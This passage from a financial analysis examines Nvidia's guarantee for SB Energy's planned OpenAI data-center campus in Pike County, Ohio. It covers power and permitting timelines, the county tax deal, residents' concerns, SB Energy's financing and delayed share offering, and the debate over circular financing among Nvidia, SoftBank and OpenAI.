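| Unused capacity | Nvidia, September 2025 | CoreWeave | $6.3 billion at first | Until April 2032 | CoreWeave has computing it cannot sell |
| Loss of value | Meta, October 2025 | Louisiana joint venture and its lenders | Capped; over $27 billion of project debt | First 16 years | Meta leaves and the campus is worth too little |
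| Loss of value | Meta, 2026 | El Paso joint venture and its lenders | Threshold of about $13 billion | First 16 years | Meta leaves and the campus is worth too little |
| Loan | Broadcom, June 2026 | Lenders on Anthropic's chips | Up to $29 billion | 5-year leases | Anthropic defaults and the racks sell for too little |
| Loss of value, with some rent and power | Nvidia, August 2026 | SB Energy and its lenders | Up to $105 billion | 20 years for each phase | OpenAI defaults and SB Energy recovers too little |

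The amounts are not strictly comparable because Nvidia's $105 billion is a maximum, the CoreWeave figure is the initial value of an order, and the El Paso figure is a threshold for the campus's value. Alphabet's total includes the guarantees for TeraWulf and Cipher, so adding the rows together would count those guarantees twice.

### What is new in Ohio

The guarantee's size is new, especially for a single site. Even with $27.7 billion of unsigned guarantees and another $22.8 billion that mainly helps partners order power equipment, Alphabet's total would be $98.5 billion, which is below Nvidia's cap. The guaranteed half of the Ohio campus is about three times as large as Anthropic's five Fluidstack sites combined. Those sites are in different places and belong to several developers, so Anthropic can still use the others if one developer fails or one site gets its power late, while SB Energy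 has to deliver all 4.25 IT-GW in Pike County.

The 20-year guarantee is somewhat longer than the others in the table. A lease of that length is not new for an AI lab. In July Anthropic signed a 20-year lease with TeraWulf for a campus in Kentucky, worth about $19 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic inks 20-year lease with TeraWulf*. Fluidstack's commitment at Abernathy lasts 25 years, but Google backs only $1.3 billion of the $9.5 billion contract, and Alphabet's 15-year limit suggests that its support there will end well before the contract does.

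Nvidia's guarantee combines two kinds of support that other chip suppliers had already given. Broadcom had guaranteed a single lab's payments two months earlier. Google had been backing the buildings that house its chips for a year, although Fluidstack was the intermediary between Google and Anthropic in those deals. Nvidia is guaranteeing the site and buildings that OpenAI will rent directly.

Guaranteeing a building exposes a chip supplier to risk for much longer than guaranteeing equipment. Broadcom backed equipment that was about to be delivered, and its risk should end after five years of payments. Nvidia's guarantee could outlast three or four sets of chips, so Nvidia has a stronger reason than Broadcom to insist on exclusivity.

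Nvidia may also have less use than Google for the property if the tenant fails. Jordan Chalfin, an analyst at the credit research firm CreditSights, argued that Google's maximum exposure was not too worrying, partly because Google could take over a failed tenant's lease and get scarce computing space for itself or its customers. Google has a large cloud business that could use the space. Nvidia rents computing for its own research, but 4.25 gigawatts is probably far more than it could use, so it would need to find another tenant.

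## Can the campus be built and powered on time?

The first 800 megawatts of the campus could plausibly open in 2028, because most of their power will come through lines that already reach the site. The rest will probably be late. It needs several gas plants, a pipeline and three large transmission lines, and as of the end of November 2026 regulators had apparently not given final approval to any of them. Even the half that Nvidia has guaranteed depends on a gas plant whose developer had not applied for a permit as of mid-November.

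### The old uranium plant and the land around it

The Atomic Energy Commission chose the site in 1952 for its power and water, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant stopped enriching uranium in 2001, but the heavy transmission lines that served it remain. In its listing documents, SB Energy attributes some of the lines' spare capacity to the plant's retirement.

SB Energy expects to put a substantial majority of the campus's buildings on private land outside the old plant, according to company filings cited in Salley's *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (2026). That land covers about 2,700 acres next to the federal site, according to SB Energy's *FAST 41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center*, a request for help with federal permits.

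The Department of Energy is leasing the federal land to SB Energy and controls a water system that the developers hope to use. The Commerce Department is to own the gas plants jointly with an entity of Japan's state-owned export bank, but the funding is not settled. AEP Ohio, the local electric utility, will build the transmission lines.

The campus may have to compete with AEP's other projects for crews and equipment, because it accounts for only about an eighth of the capacity that AEP's parent company has under contract with very large customers. That total rose 22% to 84 gigawatts in the autumn, mainly because of the campus, according to Howland (2026), in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*.

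### How the power is supposed to arrive

OpenAI expects 800 megawatts, largely from AEP's existing lines. That would be enough to power one data-center building and part of a second. The rest of the campus needs new power plants and new lines.

Natural gas would provide 9.2 of the planned 10 gigawatts of new generation, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee*. The August announcements did not identify the source of the other 0.8 gigawatts.

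SB Energy does not expect to own or operate the gas plants. Another SoftBank affiliate is developing them, Latitude Media reported, so SB Energy depends on that affiliate to finish them before its buildings need the power.

The plants will connect to the regional grid, which PJM Interconnection operates across Ohio and a dozen other states. Some of the gas generation would be at the far end of a new power line about 51 miles long (Salley, 2026, *Hearing set Oct. 27 in Jackson on 51-mile Baku-Gavin line*), so the campus needs the line as well as the plant.

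That line, Baku-Gavin, is one of three that AEP plans to build at 765 kilovolts, the highest voltage in use on the US grid. All three will meet at Baku, a new substation near Piketon. The other two run north to Pickaway County and south to Lawrence County. AEP Transmission's *Piketon Area Improvements Project* explains that the campus needs several lines so the grid can keep operating if one fails. SB Energy (2026) put the cost of the new grid infrastructure at $4.2 billion or more.

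New power plants normally wait in a long queue while PJM studies whether the grid can handle them. Ohio asked PJM to use a different procedure, the State Agreement Approach, which New Jersey had used for offshore wind. On 13 October PJM submitted a signed study agreement to federal energy regulators, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *SoftBank Ohio Gas Plants Get Express Lane Around PJM's Clogged Queue* (2026).

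PJM will study the whole project together, including roughly 10 gigawatts of data-center demand and 10.2 gigawatts of gas plants (Howland, 2026, *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*). This should save time, but PJM could still find that the grid needs more work than AEP has planned.

### How other electricity customers are meant to be protected

OpenAI has said that SB Energy will pay the full cost of the grid upgrades and new lines, and that other customers in Ohio and the region will pay none of it. AEP also says that its customer has committed to pay. The commitment matters because, under PJM's rules, customers in the state that requests a State Agreement project normally pay for it.

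The commitment depends on SB Energy's ability to pay. If the developer ran out of money after AEP had built a line, AEP would have to recover the cost some other way, and neither company has published what security AEP would hold. Nvidia's guarantee covers some transmission-related costs, but it was made to the landlord, not to AEP's other customers.

Federal rules may not help much. In July, consumer advocates from five states complained that a federal order on large electricity users in PJM's region had not settled who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

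SB Energy's promise to pay for the lines also doesn't cover the price of electricity. PJM's market is already short of generating capacity, and according to Latitude Media, PJM is very unlikely to be able to supply the whole campus without the new plants. If the buildings opened before the plants, they would draw on the existing supply, and prices could rise even though SB Energy had paid for every line. The first 800 megawatts will probably have this effect on a small scale.

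### Permits, gas and turbines

The table gives the latest known status of each part of the project. Most of it comes from Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the regulators' case files in November.

| Part of the project | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| First data-center buildings | Land cleared near two building sites, no foundations |
| Army Corps of Engineers permit | SB Energy applied on 27 May |
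| 1.77-gigawatt gas plant | Staff report due 5 December; hearings on 10 December and 6 January |
| 5-gigawatt gas plant | No full application by 16 November |
| Gas plant of about 3.5 gigawatts | Appears only in PJM's filing |
| 33-mile gas pipeline | No application by 12 November |
| Baku-Gavin line | Settlement filed 3 November, subject to PJM's study |
| Other two 765-kilovolt lines | Planned; both need state approval |

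The three gas plants total about 10.3 gigawatts, more than the 9.2 in SB Energy's filing. A company called Portsmouth Gas DevCo has brought the first two before the Ohio Power Siting Board, which approves power plants and transmission lines. SB Energy has not explained how that company's plants relate to the 9.2 gigawatts.

The board seems willing to approve gas plants for data centers. On 19 November it approved two, one with 1.35 gigawatts of generation, according to Pickerington Online's *OPSB Approves Natural Gas Power Plant in Millersport* (2026). But those plants will each supply a neighboring data center without connecting to the grid, while the Piketon plants also need PJM's study and the new lines.

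The siting board has no authority over the data centers themselves. On the private land, SB Energy needs an individual permit from the Army Corps, which developers generally need before filling streams or wetlands on a large scale. The permit requires a federal environmental review, and SB Energy is also consulting the Fish and Wildlife Service about bats that may live on the site. SB Energy has a state stormwater authorization for construction, but the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency's records do not show final approval for every proposed facility, Salley found.

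The 33-mile pipeline could cause as much delay as the power plants, since the plants cannot run without gas. It needs its own land rights and permits, and the work cannot get far until someone applies for the permits.

It is unclear whether the campus will get its turbines on time. On 10 November SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge to give up some of its reservations for power equipment. Nine days later, SB Energy still claimed in an amended filing to have access to "turbine reservations that meet our project timelines". Both could be true if SoftBank gave up equipment meant for other sites, but neither company has said which reservations SoftBank dropped. A developer that lost its place in the queue for turbines could wait years for another.

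In September, SB Energy described the gas plants as not yet "financed, constructed or contracted". In November it removed the word "contracted", which probably means that at least part of the work is now under contract, though SB Energy gave no details.

### Seventeen buildings by 2032

SB Energy has a separate lease with an OpenAI affiliate for each of seventeen buildings. Nine of the buildings total 4,248 megawatts of IT power and the other eight total 3,776. Both groups average exactly 472 megawatts per building, so the buildings are probably identical. The nine phases in Nvidia's guarantee are probably the first nine buildings.

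PJM's filing puts the campus's total demand at about 9,570 megawatts, or roughly 560 megawatts per building. The nine guaranteed buildings would therefore need about 5.1 gigawatts.

| Source of power | Amount | Buildings it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Existing lines | 0.8 GW | 1.4 |
| 1.77-gigawatt gas plant | 1.77 GW | 3.1 |
| Both together | 2.57 GW | 4.6 |
| Needed for the guaranteed half | 5.1 GW | 9 |

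Even if the siting board approves the 1.77-gigawatt plant this winter, the existing lines and that plant could supply only four complete buildings, with little to spare if a turbine broke down. The other five would need about 2.5 gigawatts from the larger plants or from PJM's existing supply.

Nvidia expects all nine phases to open by 2030. If the developer of the 5-gigawatt plant applies in early 2027, the siting board takes a year to decide, and construction takes another three years, the plant will be finished in early 2031. These durations are assumptions, and the developer could start some turbines before the rest of the plant is ready. But the plan leaves very little room for a lawsuit, a late pipeline or a shortage of turbines.

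The buildings are less of a worry, at least at first. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, had its first two buildings running in September 2025, about 15 months after construction began. If SB Energy laid foundations in early 2027 and worked at a similar speed, it could open a building in 2028. The Ohio buildings are about three times the size of those in Abilene, so they could well take longer.

SB Energy would then have to keep building much faster than Abilene's developers planned to. They planned eight buildings and 1.2 gigawatts in about two years, or 0.6 gigawatts a year. In Ohio, SB Energy would have to build about 1.6 gigawatts a year for six years. OpenAI expects the work to create 35,000 construction jobs in a county with fewer than 30,000 residents, so most of the workers will have to come from elsewhere.

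SB Energy's record is little help in judging whether it can finish the campus on time, because its first two data centers, Cosmos and Milam County in Texas, were still under construction in September, according to Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026). Cosmos has about 50 megawatts of IT capacity and Milam County has 753, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026). A single Ohio building would be more than nine times as large as Cosmos. Progress at Milam County over the next year will be the best available evidence of whether SB Energy can build at this scale.

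In May, before OpenAI signed, Gearino (2026) reported in *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* that outside analysts saw more pitfalls than promise in the gas plant.

SB Energy could also lose its tenant if the project is long delayed. The leases give OpenAI termination rights and other remedies tied to construction milestones, including connecting water, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The milestone dates are not public. OpenAI might accept a late building if computing were still scarce, but it could use its termination rights to leave if it no longer wanted the space.

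### What the county would get

The term sheet that Pike County's commissioners approved on 18 November would exempt each data-center building from property tax for 15 years. In exchange, SB Energy would make payments that the county values at $1.5 billion, mainly for schools, the county government and two townships. The exemption does not cover the power plants or AEP's transmission facilities.

The payments depend on how much SB Energy builds. It would pay $120 million between signing a final agreement and September 2029, even if no buildings were operating. After that, Pike County would receive about $5.4 million a year for each operating building, for 15 years. All seventeen buildings would bring in $92 million a year, or $1.38 billion over the 15 years, the rest of the $1.5 billion. If SB Energy stopped after the nine buildings that Nvidia has guaranteed, the total would be about $850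 million.

The county could receive more, but on less certain terms:

- **$300 million for other local governments and a community foundation.** SB Energy would pay this in three parts as it obtained construction financing for the first, third and fifth buildings. It would owe the money only if a new county port authority exempted its construction materials from sales tax.
- **$1.5 billion to $2.25 billion to replace lost sales tax.** This would guarantee the county some income if the state exempted the computing equipment. The conditions still depend on SB Energy's talks with Ohio.
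- **Yearly payments to the community foundation.** The two sides have not agreed on an amount.

SB Energy and OpenAI have each promised $40 million for a community fund. At the November meeting, the commissioners presented the whole deal as the largest community benefit package in the country.

The property-tax exemption is probably worth far more to SB Energy than it would pay in return. At Burke's estimate of $10 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt for land, power and shell, one building would cost $4.7 billion to $9.4 billion. A 1% tax on that would be $47 million to $94 million a year, compared with the $5.4 million payment. This comparison is rough because the taxable value could be much lower than the construction cost. It also assumes that SB Energy would build in Pike County without the exemption. If it would build elsewhere instead, the county would receive neither the tax nor the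 payments.

### Residents' objections

One complaint is about how the commissioners reached their decision. Salley reported that the negotiators finished the term sheet at 1:30 in the morning and the commissioners voted on it later that day, having first seen the complete document at the meeting. The presiding commissioner replied that the board had shared the document with the public as soon as it received it and wanted to be "absolutely transparent".

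That answers the criticism about secrecy better than the one about haste, because the commissioners could have waited until after the public meeting on 24 November. But residents can still influence the deal, since the term sheet is not binding and the county has invited comments before it signs a final agreement.

Water is another concern, as many data centers evaporate large amounts of it to stay cool. OpenAI says this one will use air-cooled systems that recirculate water in a closed loop. Once the systems are full, it expects the campus to need about as much water as an office building with the same number of people, and much less than the uranium plant used. SB Energy says in its listing documents that filling the systems will take "significant initial volumes of water". OpenAI has promised to publish the expected water use once the design is final, so residents cannot yet check its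 comparisons.

Contamination is a sensitive subject in Piketon. In 2019 the local school district closed a middle school near the plant after reports of radioactive material there, although the Department of Energy maintained that the levels were too low to threaten health. Cancer came up again at the commissioners' meeting in November.

OpenAI describes the federal part of the campus as "remediated land". Building mostly on private property should reduce digging at the old plant, but that property is next door to the plant, and residents may reasonably want to see soil tests before excavation begins there. SB Energy said in its federal notice that it had completed environmental surveys of its private land, but it did not include the results.

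The Ohio Environmental Council, the Buckeye Environmental Network and Save Ohio Parks oppose the Baku-Gavin transmission project. The line would cross three counties on steel towers 155 to 200 feet tall, in a cleared strip about 200 feet wide. AEP says it used comments from landowners and local officials to choose its preferred route.

The 9.2 gigawatts of gas plants would emit roughly 24 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year if they were efficient and ran at 80% of capacity. They would also emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. OpenAI's August commitments to the county cover water, jobs and the cost of power, but do not limit these emissions.

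## Who pays for construction?

SB Energy has to pay for the Ohio data centers, mostly with money it has yet to raise. It expects to spend about $176 billion over roughly six years, including spending on its smaller Texas projects. At the end of September, it had about $1 billion in cash that it was free to use. Nvidia's guarantee on a building generally takes effect only when OpenAI's lease there begins, so until then SB Energy, SoftBank and their lenders bear the cost of any delay or overrun.

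### Spending first, rent later

Data centers account for $173 billion of the planned spending, according to Quartr. That is about $19.7 billion for each of the 8.8 IT-GW that SB Energy has under contract. This average is near the top of Burke's range for land, power and shell, and above Huang's estimate of $15 billion to $17 billion. At that rate, each of the seventeen Ohio buildings would cost about $9.3 billion, the nine that Nvidia has guaranteed about $84 billion, and the whole campus about $158 billion.

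The expected rent is much larger than the construction cost but comes much later. SB Energy's data-center contracts are worth about $430 billion. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is roughly $1.15 billion a year for each Ohio building and nearly $20 billion a year for all seventeen. The annual rent for all seventeen would equal about a fifth of the revenue OpenAI expects in 2027.

Only about a tenth of the contract revenue, or $43 billion, should arrive within six years, according to a Reuters Breakingviews analysis cited in 金融界's *手握4300亿美元远期合同仍难打动投资者！软银旗下SB Energy考虑推迟IPO，600亿美元估值遇冷* (2026). SB Energy would have to raise the other $133 billion from investors and lenders, plus more to cover interest and running costs.

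A cost overrun would add to this sum. Developers often pass some of that risk to an outside contractor by agreeing on a fixed price. SB Energy manages its own design and construction, according to Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy*, so it can pass on only as much risk as its subcontractors and suppliers will accept. The leases might let it charge OpenAI more rent if the buildings cost more, but the companies have not published the leases. Nvidia would have to agree before its guarantee covered any increase.

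The guarantee is still useful before a building opens, because a bank considering a construction loan can worry less about OpenAI's credit in 2040 and focus more on whether SB Energy can finish the building. That is a serious concern, since SB Energy has only 223 employees and little experience building data centers.

### What SB Energy has raised and what it still needs

| Source of money | Amount | What it would pay for | Status |
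|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and SoftBank | $1 billion | SB Energy's general growth | Raised |
| Ares, an investment firm | $800 million | SB Energy's general growth | Raised |
| Nvidia | $3 billion | General corporate purposes | Agreed, in two halves |
| Public share offering | $5–7 billion | General corporate purposes | Planned, but delayed |
| Japanese funding | $33.3 billion | Gas plants | Announced, but not settled |
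| Loans and bonds for Ohio | Probably over $100 billion | Data centers | Planned |

The first $1.8 billion is the most certain funding, though SB Energy also has to build two Texas campuses with it. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that Ares provided its $800 million as redeemable preferred equity. Holders of preferred shares usually get paid before ordinary shareholders, and SB Energy may have to buy these shares back, so Ares's money is more like a loan than SoftBank's investment is.

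Half of Nvidia's $3 billion is for buying shares privately at the time of the public offering, so delaying the offering probably delays that money. The other half is a prepaid forward, a contract in which Nvidia pays first and receives its shares later.

The $33.3 billion of Japanese funding, announced in March 2026, is for power generation, not the data centers. If the money came late, SB Energy could end up with finished buildings that have no electricity and therefore earn no rent.

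Most of the money for the buildings will have to come from lenders. If they covered 80% of the $173 billion, SB Energy's shareholders would need to supply about $35 billion. The equity in the table adds up to $11.8 billion at most, including a share offering that has not happened.

SB Energy does not need the other $23 billion all at once. Once a building opens, SB Energy could replace the construction debt with a larger loan and put the difference into the next building. At 6% interest, with the 25% safety margin used earlier, rent of $1.15 billion a year supports a 20-year loan of about $10.6 billion, more than the building's estimated cost. At 10%, it supports only $7.8 billion, and SB Energy would have nothing left over. Nvidia's guarantee could therefore help pay for later buildings by lowering the interest rate on the finished ones.

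SB Energy has borrowed to build a data center before, but on a far smaller scale. In May it sold its first high-yield bonds to finance a 50-megawatt data center in Austin, its largest project financing until then, according to Milbank (2026), a law firm that worked on the deal. Four Points News reported that the customer there is SoftBank, SB Energy's parent, so the bond investors were relying on SoftBank for the rent. By the end of September SB Energy owed $4.6 billion, $1.2 billion of it due within a year.

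SB Energy does not seem to have announced a construction loan for the Ohio data center. Its term sheet with Pike County ties some payments to the financing of particular buildings. This suggests that SB Energy plans to borrow for one building or a few at a time, and that it had not closed the first loan by 18 November.

Oracle is developing Project Jupiter, a 4.5-gigawatt campus in New Mexico, for OpenAI, and $18 billion of the project's loans recently traded at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to 卜 in *全球最大数据中心融资遇阻！ 软银旗下SB Energy IPO延期，500亿美元估值遭质疑*. Residents object to the project's effects on water and air, and the state land office refused to approve a gas pipeline. The Ohio campus also needs a new pipeline and faces similar objections, so SB Energy's lenders may ask for a higher interest rate.

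### The attempt to sell shares

SB Energy announced in May that it would file confidentially for a US listing, according to Bloomberg Government's *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026). It published its registration statement (Form S-1) on 1 September. Under the filing, management can spend the proceeds on projects other than the Ohio data center, on running costs or on acquisitions, although press reports have described the offering as a way to pay for the data center.

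Along with the seventeen Ohio leases, SB Energy gave OpenAI warrants, valued at $5.5 billion, to buy its shares, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*. The warrants are in effect a discount on the rent. They cost SB Energy no cash now, but they could reduce the stakes of its other shareholders, including anyone who buys in the offering.

SB Energy warned investors that it might finish its projects late or not at all. It also mentioned long waits for power equipment and growing opposition to data centers, Latitude Media reported. The company called itself "substantially dependent" on OpenAI as a tenant and shareholder, and linked its project financing to OpenAI's performance under the leases, according to Kotak Neo's *SB Energy Files For US IPO, Eyes Nasdaq Listing*.

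Noncash items made up most of the loss in the filing for the first nine months. Of the $1.91 billion loss attributable to shareholders, $1.2 billion came from a change in the value of warrants and $594 million from pay in company stock. Without those and similar noncash items, the loss was $117 million. Kotak Neo attributed the first-half loss of about $3.2 billion largely to investment in data centers, but the nine-month accounts point to a different cause.

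The nine-month loss is oddly smaller than the six-month loss, so the two figures may measure different things. If they are comparable, SB Energy made a profit of about $1.3 billion in the third quarter, perhaps because the warrants lost value as expectations for the share price fell. A gain of that kind would not have provided any cash for construction.

SB Energy had hoped to list in September but moved the date to the middle or end of October, according to a 23 September report citing The New York Times. Investors doubted that the company was worth $50 billion or more, and the banks had not found enough buyers in the intended price range. SB Energy had tried to reassure investors on a call with OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, and its head of infrastructure, Sachin Katti. Some investors took the call as a sign that the company knew about their doubts.

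A Bloomberg report from the same day, relayed by 황 (2026), in *[미국 특징주] SB에너지, IPO 착수...SEC 심사 마무리되면 로드쇼*, gave a more routine account, that SB Energy was preparing to start formal investor presentations as soon as the Securities and Exchange Commission finished reviewing the filing. Both accounts could be right, but weak demand better explains why SB Energy then missed its October target too.

By 22 October, The Information was reporting that the listing might be delayed until December or 2027. The banks valued SB Energy at about $60 billion, but investors still resisted because that valuation depended entirely on future rent. 金融界 also reported that the market for such companies had worsened. The Australian cloud provider Firmus had withdrawn its offering, and one of CoreWeave's bonds was yielding 15.76%.

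金融界 calculated that $60 billion was about 216 times SB Energy's annualized revenue, but acknowledged that this compares the price of a future data-center business with sales from solar farms and batteries. A rough estimate of the leases' present value is more useful. It assumes that SB Energy spends the $173 billion three years from now and collects $21.5 billion of rent a year for 20 years, starting five years from now. After construction costs, the leases would be worth about $50 billion today at a discount rate of 6%, $18 billion at 8%, and less than zero at 10%.

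That estimate leaves out running costs, taxes and any value the buildings have after the leases end. But even the 6% case falls short of $60 billion, and 6% is a low return for this much risk, given that ten-year US government bonds were paying nearly 5% in late October. The investors' objection to the price therefore seems reasonable, even for someone who expects OpenAI to pay its rent in full.

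SB Energy's executives were waiting to see how investors received Anthropic's listing, which they expected in November. A strong debut might have allowed SB Energy to go ahead with its own listing in December. When SB Energy amended its filing on 19 November, it still had not set a price.

### SoftBank's stake in the tenant

SoftBank is the obvious source of extra money if SB Energy runs short, but a parent company is not automatically responsible for its subsidiary's debts. SoftBank does not appear to have publicly promised to cover overruns in Ohio.

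SoftBank also pays a lot to borrow. In September it announced about $11.1 billion of foreign-currency bonds, including dollar bonds that mature in seven and a half years and pay 9.75%. Borrowing $2 billion at that rate for one Ohio building would cost it $195 million a year in interest, starting well before the building earned any rent. The price of insuring SoftBank's debt had recently been near a four-year high, and by 22 October its shares had lost about half their value since June, according to 金融界.

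SoftBank, already one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, planned to use most of the bond money to pay for its investment in OpenAI. It now controls the landlord and has invested borrowed money in the tenant. A 10% stake, for example, would be worth $125 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI sought this autumn. If OpenAI's value fell by a third, that stake would lose more than $40 billion, several times what SB Energy hopes to raise from the public.

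SoftBank's support is most dependable against ordinary construction problems and much less dependable if OpenAI fails as a tenant. If a missing turbine delays a building while OpenAI is doing well, SoftBank has a reason to help and valuable OpenAI shares to sell or borrow against. If OpenAI is in trouble, those shares lose value just when SB Energy's lenders start asking for more money. Lenders have already cut the size of one loan secured on the shares.

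### How a lender to one building gets repaid

A lender to one of the nine guaranteed buildings could face any of these sequences:

- **All goes well:** lender pays for construction → building opens → OpenAI pays rent → SB Energy repays the lender.
- **Construction is late:** lender pays for construction → no rent arrives and generally no guarantee applies → interest builds up → SB Energy or SoftBank adds money → building opens → rent begins.
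- **OpenAI defaults after opening:** rent stops → Nvidia covers some lease and power costs → SB Energy relets or sells the building → Nvidia pays any shortfall below the guaranteed minimum value → SB Energy repays the lender.

Suppose the building costs $9.3 billion, and SB Energy pays $1.9 billion and borrows the other $7.4 billion at 8% interest. Repaying the loan in equal installments over 20 years would cost about $750 million a year. If all goes well, the estimated rent of $1.15 billion a year covers this and leaves $400 million for other costs and the owners.

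If the building opens a year late, the lender is owed about $600 million more in interest. If it also costs 20% more than planned, SB Energy needs another $1.9 billion. Together these add $2.5 billion, more than SB Energy's original contribution to the building. A lender might then extend the loan or lend more, because an unfinished data center is worth little to anyone else. The worst outcome for the lender is that OpenAI uses its right to terminate the lease over a missed construction milestone. The lender would then have a claim on an unfinished building with no tenant and probably no payment from Nvidia.

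If OpenAI instead defaults three years after the building opens, SB Energy still owes the lender about $6.9 billion. Suppose the guaranteed minimum value is then $8 billion and a sale brings in $5 billion after costs. Nvidia pays the $3 billion difference, the lender is repaid in full, and SB Energy keeps about $1.1 billion. The lender could still lose money if the guaranteed minimum were lower than the debt, but it can read the confidential schedule before deciding how much to lend.

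Without a guarantee, the same sale would leave the lender $1.9 billion short. Lenders to the other eight buildings face that risk for now. If Nvidia does not extend its support, OpenAI has to find another guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE's account of the prospectus.

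## Is this circular financing?

The arrangement is circular financing by the usual definition, because Nvidia has put both money and credit behind OpenAI, a customer whose purchases will become Nvidia's revenue. But the Ohio guarantee cannot have inflated any sales Nvidia has reported so far, because the campus has no buildings yet for chips. Two other criticisms are stronger. Cheap credit may be leading AI companies to buy computing before their own customers can pay for it, and a few closely linked companies would lose money together if OpenAI failed.

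### Who pays whom

The table lists the main payments and promises among the four companies.

| From | To | What | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30 billion for shares | Cash for equity | Paid by July 2026 |
| SoftBank | OpenAI | One of the largest shareholdings | Cash for equity | Still raising money for it in September |
| OpenAI | SB Energy | $500 million | Cash for equity | Raised in January 2026 |
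| SoftBank | SB Energy | $500 million | Cash for equity | Raised in January 2026 |
| Nvidia | SB Energy | $3 billion for shares | Cash for equity | Agreed; half depends on the stock-market listing |
| SB Energy | OpenAI | Warrants valued at $5.5 billion | Equity, no cash | Granted with the leases |
| OpenAI | SB Energy | Rent, perhaps $20 billion a year for all 17 buildings | Cash | Starts in 2028 at the earliest |
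| OpenAI | Nvidia | $150–200 billion for each generation of equipment in the guaranteed half | Cash | Nvidia's forecast |
| Nvidia | SB Energy | Guarantee of up to $105 billion | Contingent | Due only if OpenAI defaults |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | Repayment of whatever Nvidia pays | Contingent | Due only after Nvidia pays |

Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI is the clearest case of cash going around in a circle. If OpenAI spends $10 billion of the money renting machines from Oracle, and Oracle spends half of that on Nvidia equipment, Nvidia gets back $5 billion as revenue and still owns its OpenAI shares. But even if OpenAI spent all $30 billion on Nvidia's products, that would cover only 5% of the $600 billion in sales Nvidia hopes to make to OpenAI through 2030.

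The money Nvidia puts into SB Energy is less likely to return to Nvidia, because SB Energy spends it on land, buildings and power, while OpenAI has to buy the chips.

The guarantee works differently again, because no cash moves unless OpenAI defaults. Nvidia lends its credit and gets orders in return.

There is also a smaller circular arrangement between OpenAI and its landlord, SB Energy. SB Energy's valuation depends almost entirely on OpenAI's promise to pay rent, and OpenAI owns shares and warrants in SB Energy. Those holdings are therefore worth more when investors have more trust in OpenAI's promise.

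### From a $100 billion plan to a $105 billion guarantee

Nvidia's original plan for OpenAI was much more circular than the Ohio deal. Under the letter of intent the companies announced in September 2025, Nvidia would have invested up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI put at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems into service, or up to $10 billion a gigawatt on average. Nvidia expects about $35 billion to $47 billion of revenue per gigawatt in Ohio, so at similar prices its investment would have covered up to 21% to 29% of what OpenAI paid Nvidia.

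By February 2026, Jensen Huang was calling the $100 billion "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). That fairly described a letter of intent, but the companies had presented the plan as a major partnership and investors had treated it as one. Nvidia then bought the $30 billion of shares as part of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March.

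The News International counted the Ohio proposal as Nvidia's third attempt in under a year to finance its biggest customer. Nvidia has put in much less cash than it planned in 2025, but the most it could lose has grown to $135 billion, made up of $30 billion of shares and the $105 billion guarantee. Nvidia may never pay anything on the guarantee.

### The critics' case

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, is the best-known critic of these arrangements. When the July talks became public, he commented, "around and around we go", Constantin reported. Burry is short Nvidia, meaning he profits if its shares fall, which is a good reason to check his claims but doesn't make them wrong.

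Burry had already made a stronger claim in November 2025, when he wrote that true end demand was tiny and that suppliers were funding almost all the customers. A year later, just after Huang's resignation, he still thought the larger threat to Nvidia was how the AI boom was financed, according to *Michael Burry Says Nvidia's Biggest Problem Isn't Jensen Huang* (Duprey, 2026).

Fortune described a wider concern among investors that Nvidia is helping to create demand for its own chips. This could happen without anyone lying. Nvidia supports a customer that could not borrow enough alone, the customer orders more equipment, and Nvidia's sales rise. Investors take the higher sales as a sign that AI is paying off, so they put more money into AI companies at higher valuations, and those companies order more equipment. Nvidia's stakes in its customers also gain value, which leaves it better able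 to support the next customer.

If this is right, strong sales are poor evidence of lasting demand, because the financing helped produce them. If nervous investors stopped funding the labs, Nvidia's sales, the value of its stakes and the quality of its guarantees would decline together.

### Nvidia's answer

NVIDIA denies that the Ohio deal is circular financing, writing on its question-and-answer page about the deal: "No. OpenAI will pay the lease."

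This is true of the deal if all goes well. But the critics complain that OpenAI could not have got the lease, or not on such good terms, without Nvidia's credit. Nvidia gives much the same reason for providing the guarantee.

Nvidia's reply also doesn't explain where OpenAI will get the money. Customers currently cover less than half of OpenAI's costs, and investors cover the rest. Nvidia supplied about a quarter of the money OpenAI raised in March, but OpenAI will probably have spent it by the time the first Ohio rent is due in 2028. Later rent will have to come from customers or new investors, so Nvidia's reply is right only if one or the other is willing to pay.

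Nvidia also compares the guarantee to the way it secures memory and manufacturing capacity ahead of demand. The comparison is partly right, since a shortage of powered sites can limit chip sales just as a shortage of memory can. But Nvidia can use the memory it buys in products for any customer, while the Ohio guarantee exposes it to the risk that one customer, OpenAI, will fail.

Nvidia's better argument is that cloud companies, businesses or other labs could take over the site's capacity if OpenAI left. Nvidia calls its computing "versatile, fungible and broadly adopted". This argument is persuasive in a strong market but much less so in a slump.

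Danni Hewson, an analyst at the investment platform AJ Bell, took a position between Nvidia's and Burry's. Hewson told Rooprai and Bautzer that there was "always going to be a degree of circular financing" in a field with so few large companies, and that the test was whether the investments eventually earned decent returns. Suppliers in other industries also finance their customers. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and a car sold on credit is still a real sale, though the carmaker gets into trouble if too many buyers cannot pay.

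### Are Nvidia's sales real?

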